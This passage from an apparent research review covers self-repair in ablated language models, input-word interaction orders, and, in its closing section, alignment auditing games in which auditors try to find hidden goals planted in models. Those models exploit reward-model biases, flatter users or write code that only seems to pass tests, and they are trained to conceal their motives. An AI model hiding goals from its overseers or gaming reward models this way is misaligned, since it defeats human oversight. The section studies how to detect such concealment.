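Rushing and Nanda found that many heads in the later layers showed repair, in models of several sizes and families. The repair was incomplete on average, but for the same head it could be close to zero on one token and larger than the original damage on another. Some heads with a large direct effect, such as one in layer 20 of Pythia-410M, showed no clear relationship between that effect and the damage from ablation. Rushing and Nanda did not match the amount of damage across models, so we can't tell from their results whether repair grows with size.

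### What produces the repair

Some repair comes from copy suppression, in which an attention head lowers the score of a token that earlier components already favor. The best-known example is L10H7 in GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers. When researchers ablate the name movers, L10H7 has less to suppress, so it subtracts less from the score, which offsets part of the drop.

Suppose a name mover adds 1 to the score and a suppression head responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a score of 0.3. Ablating the name mover removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. Ablating the suppression head raises the score by 0.7, and ablating both heads lowers it by 0.3. The pair term is the drop from ablating both heads minus the two single drops, or 0.3 − 0.3 − (−0.7) = 0.7. It is positive, as it would be for two redundant copies, even though the suppression head cannot supply the name.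 Single ablations distinguish the two cases, because ablating the suppression head raises the score, whereas ablating a spare copy would not change it.

Neurons can also compensate for an ablated head. A neuron that was partly cancelling the head's contribution may cancel less of it after the ablation, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change slightly, in ways that largely cancel out.

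Backup heads are another source of repair, but some are also active in the intact model. GPT-2 small's backup name movers sometimes copy names there on text more varied than the IOI prompts. They also start copying names on IOI when researchers feed them the residual stream that the name movers read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to a signal that a name is needed, and that the name movers usually remove this signal before the backups can respond. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional answer, and each layer corrects its remaining errors. As evidence against this view, they note that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to have backups.

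The last mechanism involves no particular component. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S that is proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. If S′ is the factor after ablation and no later component responds, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

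If the original score is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this a rough figure. Because S depends on the sum of all components' outputs, an exact account of normalization has interaction terms of every order, even if most are tiny.

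### Repair of equal damage in six Pythia models

To compare models of different sizes, researchers have to do about the same amount of damage to each. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, did this on IOI in six Pythia models from 410M to 12B parameters. They ranked each model's retrieval heads, which find the right name and raise its score, by their direct contribution to the logit difference. They then zeroed as many of the top heads as it took to remove a set total contribution. Their accounting uses five quantities:

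- D, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the ablated heads no longer make.
- R, the release, is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract.
- B, the backup response, is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers.
- N, normalization, is the part of the change that these contributions miss because they all use the intact model's scaling factor.
- H, the harm, is the fall in the logit difference.

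They are related by

H = D − R − B − N.

The equation holds for any model because N is defined as whatever the other terms don't account for. Positive values of R, B and N offset the damage, and negative values add to it.

For a deficit of 0.5 logits, the 410M model repaired about 0.55, so its logit difference ended up slightly higher than before the ablation. The 12B model repaired about 0.12, which left a deficit of about 0.38. Gupta and colleagues then ran a second test on 2,000 new prompts with a larger deficit of about 0.8. The next table gives the results in logits, with B split between heads and MLP layers.

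| Pythia model | D | R | B, heads | B, MLP layers | N | H | Share of D repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
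| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models repaired all of the damage, and the three larger ones repaired less than half. Repair therefore seems to drop between 1.4B and 2.8B parameters instead of declining steadily, though each size is represented by only one trained model and another training run might give a different result.

The source of the repair also changes with size. At 410M, most of it comes from copy-suppression heads. At 1B and 1.4B, these heads contribute nothing, and other attention heads account for nearly all of the repair. From 2.8B up, neither source contributes much. The larger models have less suppression to release. In the intact 410M model, copy suppression removes about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the final logit difference, compared with 0.2 logits at 12B.

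Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models need suppression because they overshoot. When they measured the logit difference after each layer, it rose above its final value and then fell back in the four smaller models, but not in the 6.9B and 12B models. This explanation is tentative because the overshoot disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the other name. They also counted exactly two copy-suppression heads in every model, so if a larger model spreads suppression over more heads, some of the release would appear under B.

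### More responding heads, less net repair

The small backup response in the larger models could still come from many heads. For each model, Gupta and colleagues found the smallest set of heads that supplied 90% of the positive response. They then repeated the ablation with those heads fixed at their outputs from the intact model.

| Pythia model | Heads in the set | Share of all heads | Net response of all heads | Extra harm with the set held fixed |
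|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | 2.3% | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 1B | 1 | 0.8% | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| 1.4B | 14 | 3.6% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 1.9% | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 3.1% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 12B | 34 | 2.4% | 0.07 | 0.30 |

At 12B, the heads' net response is only 0.07 logits, but preventing 34 of them from responding adds 0.30 logits of harm, so these heads still offset some of the damage to the answer. The extra harm has no clear trend with model size and is largest at 2.8B.

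As with circuit size, count and share follow different trends. The number of responding heads rises from 9 in the smallest model (410M) to 34 in the largest (12B), but their share of all heads hardly changes, because the total also rises, from 384 to 1,440. The total doesn't fully explain the increase, though. The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of heads, as do the 2.8B and 6.9B models, and in both pairs more heads respond in the larger model.

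Gupta and colleagues suggest that the net response is small in larger models because some heads respond helpfully and others harmfully, so their changes cancel. They have not tested this, which could be done directly by holding the harmful responders fixed and checking whether the damage shrinks. Another possible explanation is that holding a head fixed changes the input to everything after it, so the extra harm can be larger than the head's own response.

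One of their results does fit the cancellation explanation. When they held both the backup set and the copy-suppression heads fixed, the harm in the three largest models exceeded the deficit (1.77 against 0.89 at 2.8B, and 1.02 against 0.85 at 12B). The rest of the network must then have made the damage worse, but it may respond differently when all the heads are free.

If the cancellation explanation is right, net repair can shrink while more components take part. For example, five heads in a small model might each restore 0.1 logits, for a total of 0.5. In a large model, 20 heads might each restore 0.1 while 18 others each remove 0.1, for a net total of 0.2. The large model repairs less, but a full explanation of its response has to describe 38 heads instead of five. The interaction order could still be the same, because if each head responds only to the ablation and not to the other responding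 heads, every interaction is between the ablated group and one head.

In the 1B model, the responses seem to depend on one another. A single backup head supplies at least 90% of the positive response, yet holding it fixed adds only 0.10 logits of harm. Holding the copy-suppression heads fixed as well raises the added harm to 1.04 logits. Those heads barely responded when nothing was held fixed (R = −0.05), so holding only them fixed would probably have added little harm. Most likely, they reduce their suppression only when the backup head can't respond. This would be a third-order interaction among the ablated heads, the backup head and the suppression heads, counting each group as one component. The 1B model is one of the smaller models, so high-order repair doesn't require a large one.

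### Other models and other damage

Gupta and colleagues checked part of the trend in OPT, another family of open models. For a deficit of 0.5 logits, the share of the deficit that remained after copy-suppression release, which is only one source of repair, grew with each step from 125M to 6.7B parameters. When they ablated increasing numbers of heads, both the smallest and the largest OPT model showed substantial repair, but the researchers did not match the total damage between the two models.

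Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, gave more complete evidence. The researchers reduced the weights of the retrieval heads to 4 bits and measured how much of the lost contribution reached the output. The share rose from 41% to 98% between the smallest and largest OPT models, and from 55% to 91% between the smallest and largest Pythia models, with some variation at the sizes in between. When the researchers removed half of all heads, repair declined with size if the removed heads included many of the top retrieval heads, but showed no consistent trend if the heads were chosen at random.

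All of these tests use IOI sentences built from templates. Larger models may repair other behaviors better, especially harder ones that small models can't perform.

### The dose law

These experiments compare only an intact model with a damaged one, so they cannot show whether a component responds in proportion to the damage or switches on once the damage is large enough. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore changed the damage in steps. They gave four models with 7B to 9B parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) factual statements to judge as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried more than half of the effect on the verdict.

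They describe each setting of the core by a dose, λ. At λ = 1, a core neuron has its normal value for the prompt. At λ = −1, it has its value on the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between, so it no longer indicates whether the statement is true. For example, if a neuron's value is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, doses of 1, 0 and −1 on the true statement set it to 4, 3 and 2. Zero ablation would set the neuron to 0, a dose of −3. This would push it far past its value on the false statement, whereas a dose of 0 only removes the signal.

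At each dose, the researchers measured how much each later unit contributed to the right verdict. The units were single neurons or directions in the weights of heads and MLP layers. Their law is

contribution of unit r = own_r + γ_r λ

where own_r is the unit's contribution when the core has no signal and γ_r is the slope. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, which works against the core. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

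For one counterweight neuron in the Mistral model, the fitted line is −0.39 − 0.40λ. The neuron lowers the score of the right verdict by 0.79 in the intact model (λ = 1) and by 0.39 when the core's signal is removed (λ = 0). When the signal is reversed (λ = −1), its contribution is about zero. An ordinary ablation study would record a repair of 0.40, although the neuron is only opposing the core less and has not taken over any of its work. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is a release of existing opposition, much like copy suppression.

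Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. The researchers had chosen units linked to words such as "true" and "false", so this ratio may not hold for other units. A reliable slope doesn't show that a response is linear, so Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the results at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in these results, depending on the model. A slightly curved line predicted them better, so the response is close to linear but not exactly so. For most units, the law no longer holds beyond −1, where the responses level off.

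Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on IOI in GPT-2 small, with two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed it, all as counterweights. L10H7 had by far the steepest slope, −0.89, followed by the backup head L11H2 at −0.13. Two other backup heads showed no measurable response. Ordinary ablations often fall outside the range where the law applies. For example, mean-ablating one of the name movers gave a dose above 1 or below −1 on 40% of the prompt pairs.

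Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three units that the researchers checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because deleting a value shrinks the residual stream and replacing it with its partner doesn't.

### Whether linear responses imply low-order repair

If the core counts as one component, the slope measures its pair interaction with a unit. Removing the core's signal changes the unit's contribution by −γ_r, the kind of change conditional co-ablation measures. If every unit responded only to the core and the units' contributions were additive, all of the repair would consist of pair terms. The dose law is consistent with this but doesn't establish it.

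One difficulty is that three of the four models have two core neurons, and the main experiments changed both together. Let u and v be the fractions of the signal left in the two neurons. A later unit might respond to the average of u and v, to the smaller of them or to the larger. When u and v fall together, all three responses follow the same straight line. But the pair term between the two neurons is 0 for the average, −1 for the smaller (an AND) and 1 for the larger (an OR). The interaction has order 3 in the last two cases, counting the later unit.

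Ahmad and colleagues changed the core neurons separately in some experiments. In Gemma, reversing both changed the contributions of 12 opposing units by 0.43 on average, close to the sum of 0.47 from reversing each alone (0.34 and 0.13). At the next dose, which is outside the law's range, the joint change was 0.74 and the sum was 0.94. In Mistral, the joint change was larger than the sum at low doses. The core neurons therefore interact, and the sign of the interaction differs between models, but within the law's range the interaction looks small in Gemma.

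Linear steps can also combine into a higher-order interaction. If a name mover affects one head, which affects a second head, which affects the output, ablating any of the three breaks the route. This gives a triple term, as in the toy chain. In GPT-2 small, for example, the negative name mover L11H10 did not follow the law at first, and a straight line explained only 41% of the variance in its response. L11H10 gets much of its information about the name movers through L10H7. When the researchers changed L10H7, a third component, along with the name movers, the law held and a line explained 97% of the variance.

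Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the law also doesn't rule out components that do nothing in the intact model and switch on after an ablation. To measure the order of repair, researchers would have to set the core neurons to different doses and replace several responding units in the same run. The four models are also about the same size, so the study doesn't show how repair changes with scale.

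### A search for a second circuit

A model could also repair itself by switching to a complete second circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) looks for one in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. The task is to predict whether a sentence continues with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a word like "storm".

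They first used EAP-IG to find a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85% in each model. Then they removed all of the circuit's connections and ran the search again on what was left. The best new circuits had a faithfulness of less than 0.05% in all four models. Removing only the 20 highest-scoring connections gave a similar result, with new circuits reaching 2% to 6%. Removing other sets of 20 high-scoring connections did far less damage, so these 20 are unusually important.

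The result is evidence against a compact second circuit in the 3B and 4B models as much as in GPT-2 small. Punzo and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out redundancy spread over many connections. The test could also miss backups for part of the circuit. One of the highest-scoring connections in these models runs from the input to the first MLP layer, an early step in processing the verb. If every later route depends on that step, removing it disables the backups along with the components they would replace. A search that removed only later connections could find those backups.

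## Interactions among input words in different language models

A separate line of research does measure interactions order by order, but among words in the prompt instead of heads or neurons. Researchers mask words and record how the model's prediction changes, so an interaction's order is the number of words in it. The same procedure works on any language model, which makes models easier to compare than with joint ablation. The results so far suggest that strong interactions usually involve only a few words, but they don't show whether the order changes with model size.

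### AND and OR interactions

To explain one prediction, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, choose ten meaningful words in the prompt and leave the rest in place. They mask a word by replacing its vector at the model's input with a fixed vector that stands for "no information". Ten words have 1,024 possible combinations of masked and visible words, and the researchers run the model on all of them. (Faster methods such as SPEX and ProxySPEX avoid running every combination.) Each time, they record a score for one target token:

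score = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the model gives the token. They then write the 1,024 scores as a sum of interactions. An AND interaction adds its effect only when every word in the group is visible. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" mean "beginner" only together. An OR interaction adds its effect when at least one word in the group is visible, so it describes words that can replace one another.

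AND interactions alone could reproduce all the scores, because they are the terms of the Möbius transform, but they need several terms to describe redundancy. If either of two words is enough to raise the score by 1, the AND terms are 1 for each word and −1 for the pair, while a single OR interaction of 1 gives the same scores. The researchers therefore split the score into an AND part and an OR part, and choose the split that minimizes the total size of the effects. This favors explanations with few interactions.

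The rule doesn't always determine the order. Suppose two words each add 1 to the score, whether or not the other is visible. Two single-word effects of 1 describe this exactly, but so do one AND and one OR interaction between the words, each with an effect of 1. Both descriptions have a total size of 2, but the first has order 1 and the second has order 2.

The choice of words can also make the order look lower than it is. The words that the researchers didn't choose are always visible, so an interaction between two chosen words and three others is counted as a pair. The measured order therefore covers only the ten chosen words, and the full prompt may contain interactions among more words.

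### The sparsity theorem

Ten words can form 1,023 groups, but only a few dozen usually have strong interactions. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved that a network has few strong AND interactions if it meets three conditions:

1. No interaction involves more than M words, where M is smaller than the number of words, n.
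2. On average, the score rises as more words become visible.
3. The average score doesn't fall too steeply as words disappear. If G(m) is the average gain over the fully masked prompt with m words visible, then G(k) ≥ (k/m)^p · G(m) whenever k is at most m, for some positive constant p.

In the three language models tested, p was around 0.9 to 1.5. At p = 1.5, a prompt with half its words visible must keep at least 35% of the average gain of the full prompt.

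Under these conditions, the number of strong interactions at each order grows at most as a fixed power of n, unless positive and negative interactions nearly cancel. The number of possible groups grows much faster, roughly doubling with each added word.

The theorem's first condition is a limit on interaction order, so the theorem can't show that models rely on low-order interactions. The limit can also be very loose. When Ren and colleagues compared the theorem with real models, they set the limit, M, to 9 for ten words, which rules out only the interaction among all ten. Sparsity doesn't imply low order either, since a model whose only interaction involves ten words is as sparse as one that responds to a single word.

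The evidence for low order comes from experiments on OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. Across 1,000 sentences from a question-answering dataset, high-order interactions were usually close to zero. Noise would tend to move these interactions away from zero, because a term of order k combines 2^k scores, so independent noise in the scores gives the term 2^k times as much variance as a single score.

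The table gives the average number of strong interactions per sentence, counting those at least 5% as large as the largest one.

| Model | Sentences that meet condition 2 | Strong interactions | Upper bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 184 |

The counts don't follow model size. Aquila-7B is much closer to OPT-1.3B than to LLaMA-7B, although Aquila and LLaMA have about the same number of parameters. But three models from three different families can't show whether there is a trend.

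Ren and colleagues also describe cases where interactions are not sparse. One is a task whose answer depends on whether a sequence has an odd or even number of 1s. Each added 1 reverses the answer, so the score doesn't rise steadily and no small group of inputs is informative.

### Interactions that different models share

Lou and colleagues compared interactions across about fifteen open models, from BERT-large to the 14B models Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B. They gave two models the same prompt and chose a target token that both ranked highly. An interaction counts as shared if it is strong in both models and has the same sign. They used 20 prompts from financial text and 20 from Wikipedia.

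Pairs of models shared 2 to 22 interactions per prompt, while 58 to 78 appeared in only one of the two models. The shared interactions were stronger on average and involved fewer words. Most of them raised the target token's score, whereas the unshared ones largely cancelled each other out. Between the more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the score.

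That percentage depends heavily on the cancellation, because Lou and colleagues add up the effects in each group before comparing the groups. Suppose the shared interactions add 3 to the score, while the unshared ones add 5 and subtract 4, for a net effect of 1. The shared interactions then account for 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the score, although the unshared effects are three times as large if their signs are ignored. Masking a word removes some of the unshared effects, and the rest may no longer cancel. An explanation made only of shared interactions could therefore work well on the full prompt but badly on masked ones.

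Some of the difference in order may come from chance. An input of ten words has 10 single-word effects but 252 possible five-word interactions. If two models each had five strong single-word effects at random, they would share 2.5 of them on average. If each had five strong five-word interactions at random, they would share about 0.1. Low-order interactions would overlap more even between unrelated models, so the observed overlap at each order needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance.

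The comparison also can't separate the effect of size from that of model generation or training data. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which had little in common with the advanced models, are the smallest and oldest in the set. They also learned to fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. Falcon-7B, which is almost as large as LLaMA3-8B but older, also had less in common with the advanced models, which suggests that generation or data matters. But Qwen2.5-1.5B scored low on the Wikipedia prompts even though it belongs to the same generation as Qwen2.5-14B, which suggests that size matters. Some of the advanced models are also related to each other, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, which is a Llama model with further training.

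Even without these problems, the result would show how much two models' interactions overlap, not how many words each model combines in an interaction. Two models could share most of their interactions while both relying on large groups of words.

### Size within a model family

Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, measured AND and OR interactions in five Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B parameters and found that sparsity stayed roughly stable. They also replaced the earlier theorem's conditions with two that don't limit the interaction order. These require the average score to rise as more words become visible, and to rise smoothly.

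Across the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, which included image classifiers, the 100 strongest of about 2,000 possible interactions explained 99.7% of the variance in the scores. They selected interactions by strength, whatever their order, so the result doesn't show what order is needed or how accurate single words or pairs alone would be.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, separated their results by order but measured stability instead of strength. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. For each strong interaction, they divided the change in its effect between two formats by the average size of the effect. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the effect reverses sign. In a question about which animal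 does not lay eggs, the effect of the pair "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the effect of the group "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

Within a model series, larger models had more stable interactions. Most of the improvement was in groups with up to a third of the input words. Groups with more than two thirds of the words were the least stable and improved little with size. Even the most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had an average score of 1.27, which is the score of an interaction whose effect changes by a factor of about 4.5.

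High-order interactions may look unstable partly because they combine more scores. The interaction for a pair of words combines four scores and the one for an eight-word group combines 256, so small changes in the scores can add up to a large change in the eight-word interaction. A more stable low-order interaction also isn't necessarily stronger, so the result doesn't show that larger models rely more on small groups.

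There is also some evidence that larger models use more of the context. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen compared the predictions of Pythia models from 14M to 12B parameters with simple word statistics. These included a word's overall frequency, which ignores context, and its 5-gram probability, which estimates how likely the word is from how often it follows the previous four words in the training text. By the end of training, frequency explained less of the larger models' predictions than of the smaller models', and 5-gram probability explained more.

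Using four context words allows higher-order interactions but doesn't require them. A model could approximate a 5-gram prediction by adding up the separate effects of the four words, which would be order 1. Masking experiments could distinguish this from higher-order interactions, but none of the masking studies described here used Pythia. Their results therefore can't yet be compared directly with the circuit-size and self-repair results, which mostly come from Pythia models.

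### The interaction bottleneck

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) report in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* that networks have strong low-order and high-order interactions and weak ones in between, which seems to contradict the finding that high-order interactions are weak. They found this pattern in image classifiers, in networks for 3D shapes and tabular data, and in four older language models (BERT, DistilBERT, XLNet and ALBERT).

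The conflict disappears because they use "order" for something else. They always measure the interaction between two inputs, i and j, and their order m is the number of other inputs that are visible at the time. For a set S of m visible inputs, the interaction is

score(S, i, j) − score(S, i) − score(S, j) + score(S),

which they average over all sets S of that size.

Suppose the score for a ten-word prompt rises by 1 when two particular words are both visible, and the other eight words have no effect. This is a single interaction of order 2 if order means group size. By Deng and colleagues' measure, the interaction between the two words is 1 at every order from 0 to 8, because the context makes no difference. If the score instead rises by 1 only when all ten words are visible, the order is 10 by group size, while by their measure the interaction is 1 at order 8 and 0 at every lower order.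 A strong interaction at order 8 can therefore come from a group of any size from two to ten words, so it doesn't contradict the near-zero high-order interactions that Ren and colleagues found.

Deng and colleagues explain the weak middle by the number of possible contexts. With ten words, a pair has only one context of size 0 and one of size 8, but 70 contexts of size 4. They argue that the training signal differs from one context to another, so the signals for middle orders partly cancel and the network learns those interactions poorly. Under the assumption that these signals average to zero, they prove that the learning strength at order m is proportional to

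(n − m − 1) / √(number of contexts of size m).

For ten words, the formula gives 9 at order 0, about 0.6 at order 4 and 1 at order 8. It matched the measured curves well only when n, the number of inputs in the formula, was set far below the real number. The paper justifies this choice by the redundancy of what networks learn.

The strength measure could produce a similar dip without any failure to learn. It averages each pair's interaction over all contexts of a given size before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative values cancel. If the interaction varied randomly around zero across contexts, the average of 70 independent values would be about one-eighth as large as a single value.

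### Which orders generalize

High-order interactions also seem to carry over less well to new data. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of VGG-16, an image classifier, on separate halves of a dataset. They checked which strong interactions among image patches in the first copy also appeared in the second with the same sign. Measured by total effect, over 70% of single-patch effects reappeared, compared with 33% of six-patch interactions. After eight passes through the training data, the first copy had learned mostly low-order interactions. Medium- and high-order interactions grew later, as it began to overfit.

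Low orders have an advantage by chance here too, since there are far fewer single patches than groups of six. But Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. They trained image classifiers with a penalty on either low or high orders, using their own definition of order. The classifiers penalized for high orders fitted their training data less closely but had a smaller gap between training and test performance.

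If these results hold for language models, an interaction among many words is more likely to be a quirk of one model than a pattern in the language. Such quirks could still matter for explaining that model's behavior. Neither study tested generalization on language models, so the experiments don't show whether larger language models have fewer of these quirks.

### From words to components

The interaction order among words doesn't determine the order among internal components. If a prediction depends on one word, and three redundant heads each copy that word to the output, masking words gives an order of 1, while ablating heads gives an order of 3. If instead one neuron alone produces the answer, and it is active only when five particular words are all present, masking words gives an order of 5, while ablating the neurons in that layer gives an order of 1.

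An interaction between words shows that the model combines them nonlinearly, since a purely additive model would have only single-word effects. It doesn't show where in the model this happens or how many components take part. Zhang and colleagues likewise write that these interactions belong to the whole network rather than to specific neurons.

Training can also act separately on the order of interactions among inputs and the order among hidden units. Dropout is a training method that sets randomly chosen values to zero. If it removes each value with probability p, a group of k values survives intact with probability (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.1, a pair survives 81% of the time and a group of ten 35% of the time. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, prove that dropout therefore slows the learning of high-order interactions. The order is the number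 of inputs in the group when dropout removes inputs, and the number of hidden units when it removes their outputs.

The self-repair experiments suggest that model size can change the internal interactions even when the task stays the same. Every Pythia model that Gupta and colleagues tested had to use the same names in the same IOI sentences to find the answer, but the larger models repaired much less of the damage from ablated heads.

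## Audits of models with hidden goals

An alignment audit looks for goals or habits that a model's developers did not intend. Researchers measure how well audits work with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and auditors who don't know the goal try to find it. The games also help show how much of a model's mechanism auditors need to understand. If one internal signal reveals the goal, they may be able to ignore interactions among larger groups of components.

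### Many habits with one hidden motive

The game that later studies have reused most often is built on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and others at Anthropic trained for a 2025 paper. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired its goal. The model's training text included synthetic documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the separate models that score a language model's answers during training. Some biases were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases without revealing why. To win, auditors must discover that the model acts this way to exploit known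 errors in reward models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that played the auditing game found the model's motive. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that played the same game. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its learned features. A single run succeeded 13% of the time. Because runs tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. At the 13% rate, four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time. If Anthropic pooled more than four runs, either the runs tended to fail together or the pooling lost some correct answers.

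Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. The main interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that describes the values inside a model as a sum of a few learned features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agent could win with an SAE trained on text that included the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained without them, because that SAE had no clear feature for reward models. Which features the SAE had learned therefore mattered more than how many the agent read together. This result also raises the concern that the SAE mainly served as an elaborate way to search the training data.

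### Translating activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to find the motive without using the training data. Their method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), trains two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation, here the residual stream vector at one layer and token position, into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the vector. The NLAs in the study recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

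An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then played the game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to training data, the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. The 13% from the 2025 study isn't comparable, because the agent and setup were different. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and applied the NLA across the answer. Some of the resulting texts described the habit as a known reward model bias. These descriptions were most common at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything.

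An SAE trained only on generic text found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the model's hidden motive, and it did not reliably help auditors. They could have guessed the motive from a list of such features, but they would have been reasoning from several separate readings, which wouldn't show that the features' effects on the output interact. So this result doesn't mean that auditors needed a higher-order explanation.

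It is also uncertain whether the NLA found the motive in a single activation. The copy that writes the text started out as the hidden-goal model, so it already knew about the Oxford study and may have added that knowledge when the activation contained only a hint of the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out what the model knew. But the activation must matter too, because an NLA for a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while one for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, although it often named specific biases.

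None of this was necessary when agents had access to the right training data. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often looked up "reward model" and found the fictitious study almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no advantage. Agents with data from every training stage did worse because they mostly searched the later stages. The NLA did help these agents, mainly by connecting a habit they had already noticed to the motive. It did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found.

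### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Testing a tool on one model can't show whether it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's geopolitical interests or writing code that only appears to pass its tests. Each model learned its behavior either from documents that describe it or from example conversations that show it. Every model was also trained not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

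The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and it usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. Each tool had 16 runs on each model, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
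| Simulated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. One, text completion, has the model continue plain text. Another has it write the next user message, and the third has it continue an answer that the auditor has begun. A helper model writes many varied prompts for these tools. Without the helper, the auditing agent often failed to use them, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

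Five of the tools used the model's internals. Two were steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behavior. One pushed the model toward honesty and the other toward confession. The other three tools were an SAE, a logit lens (which converts a middle layer's activation into next-token scores) and an activation oracle (a language model that answers questions about an activation).

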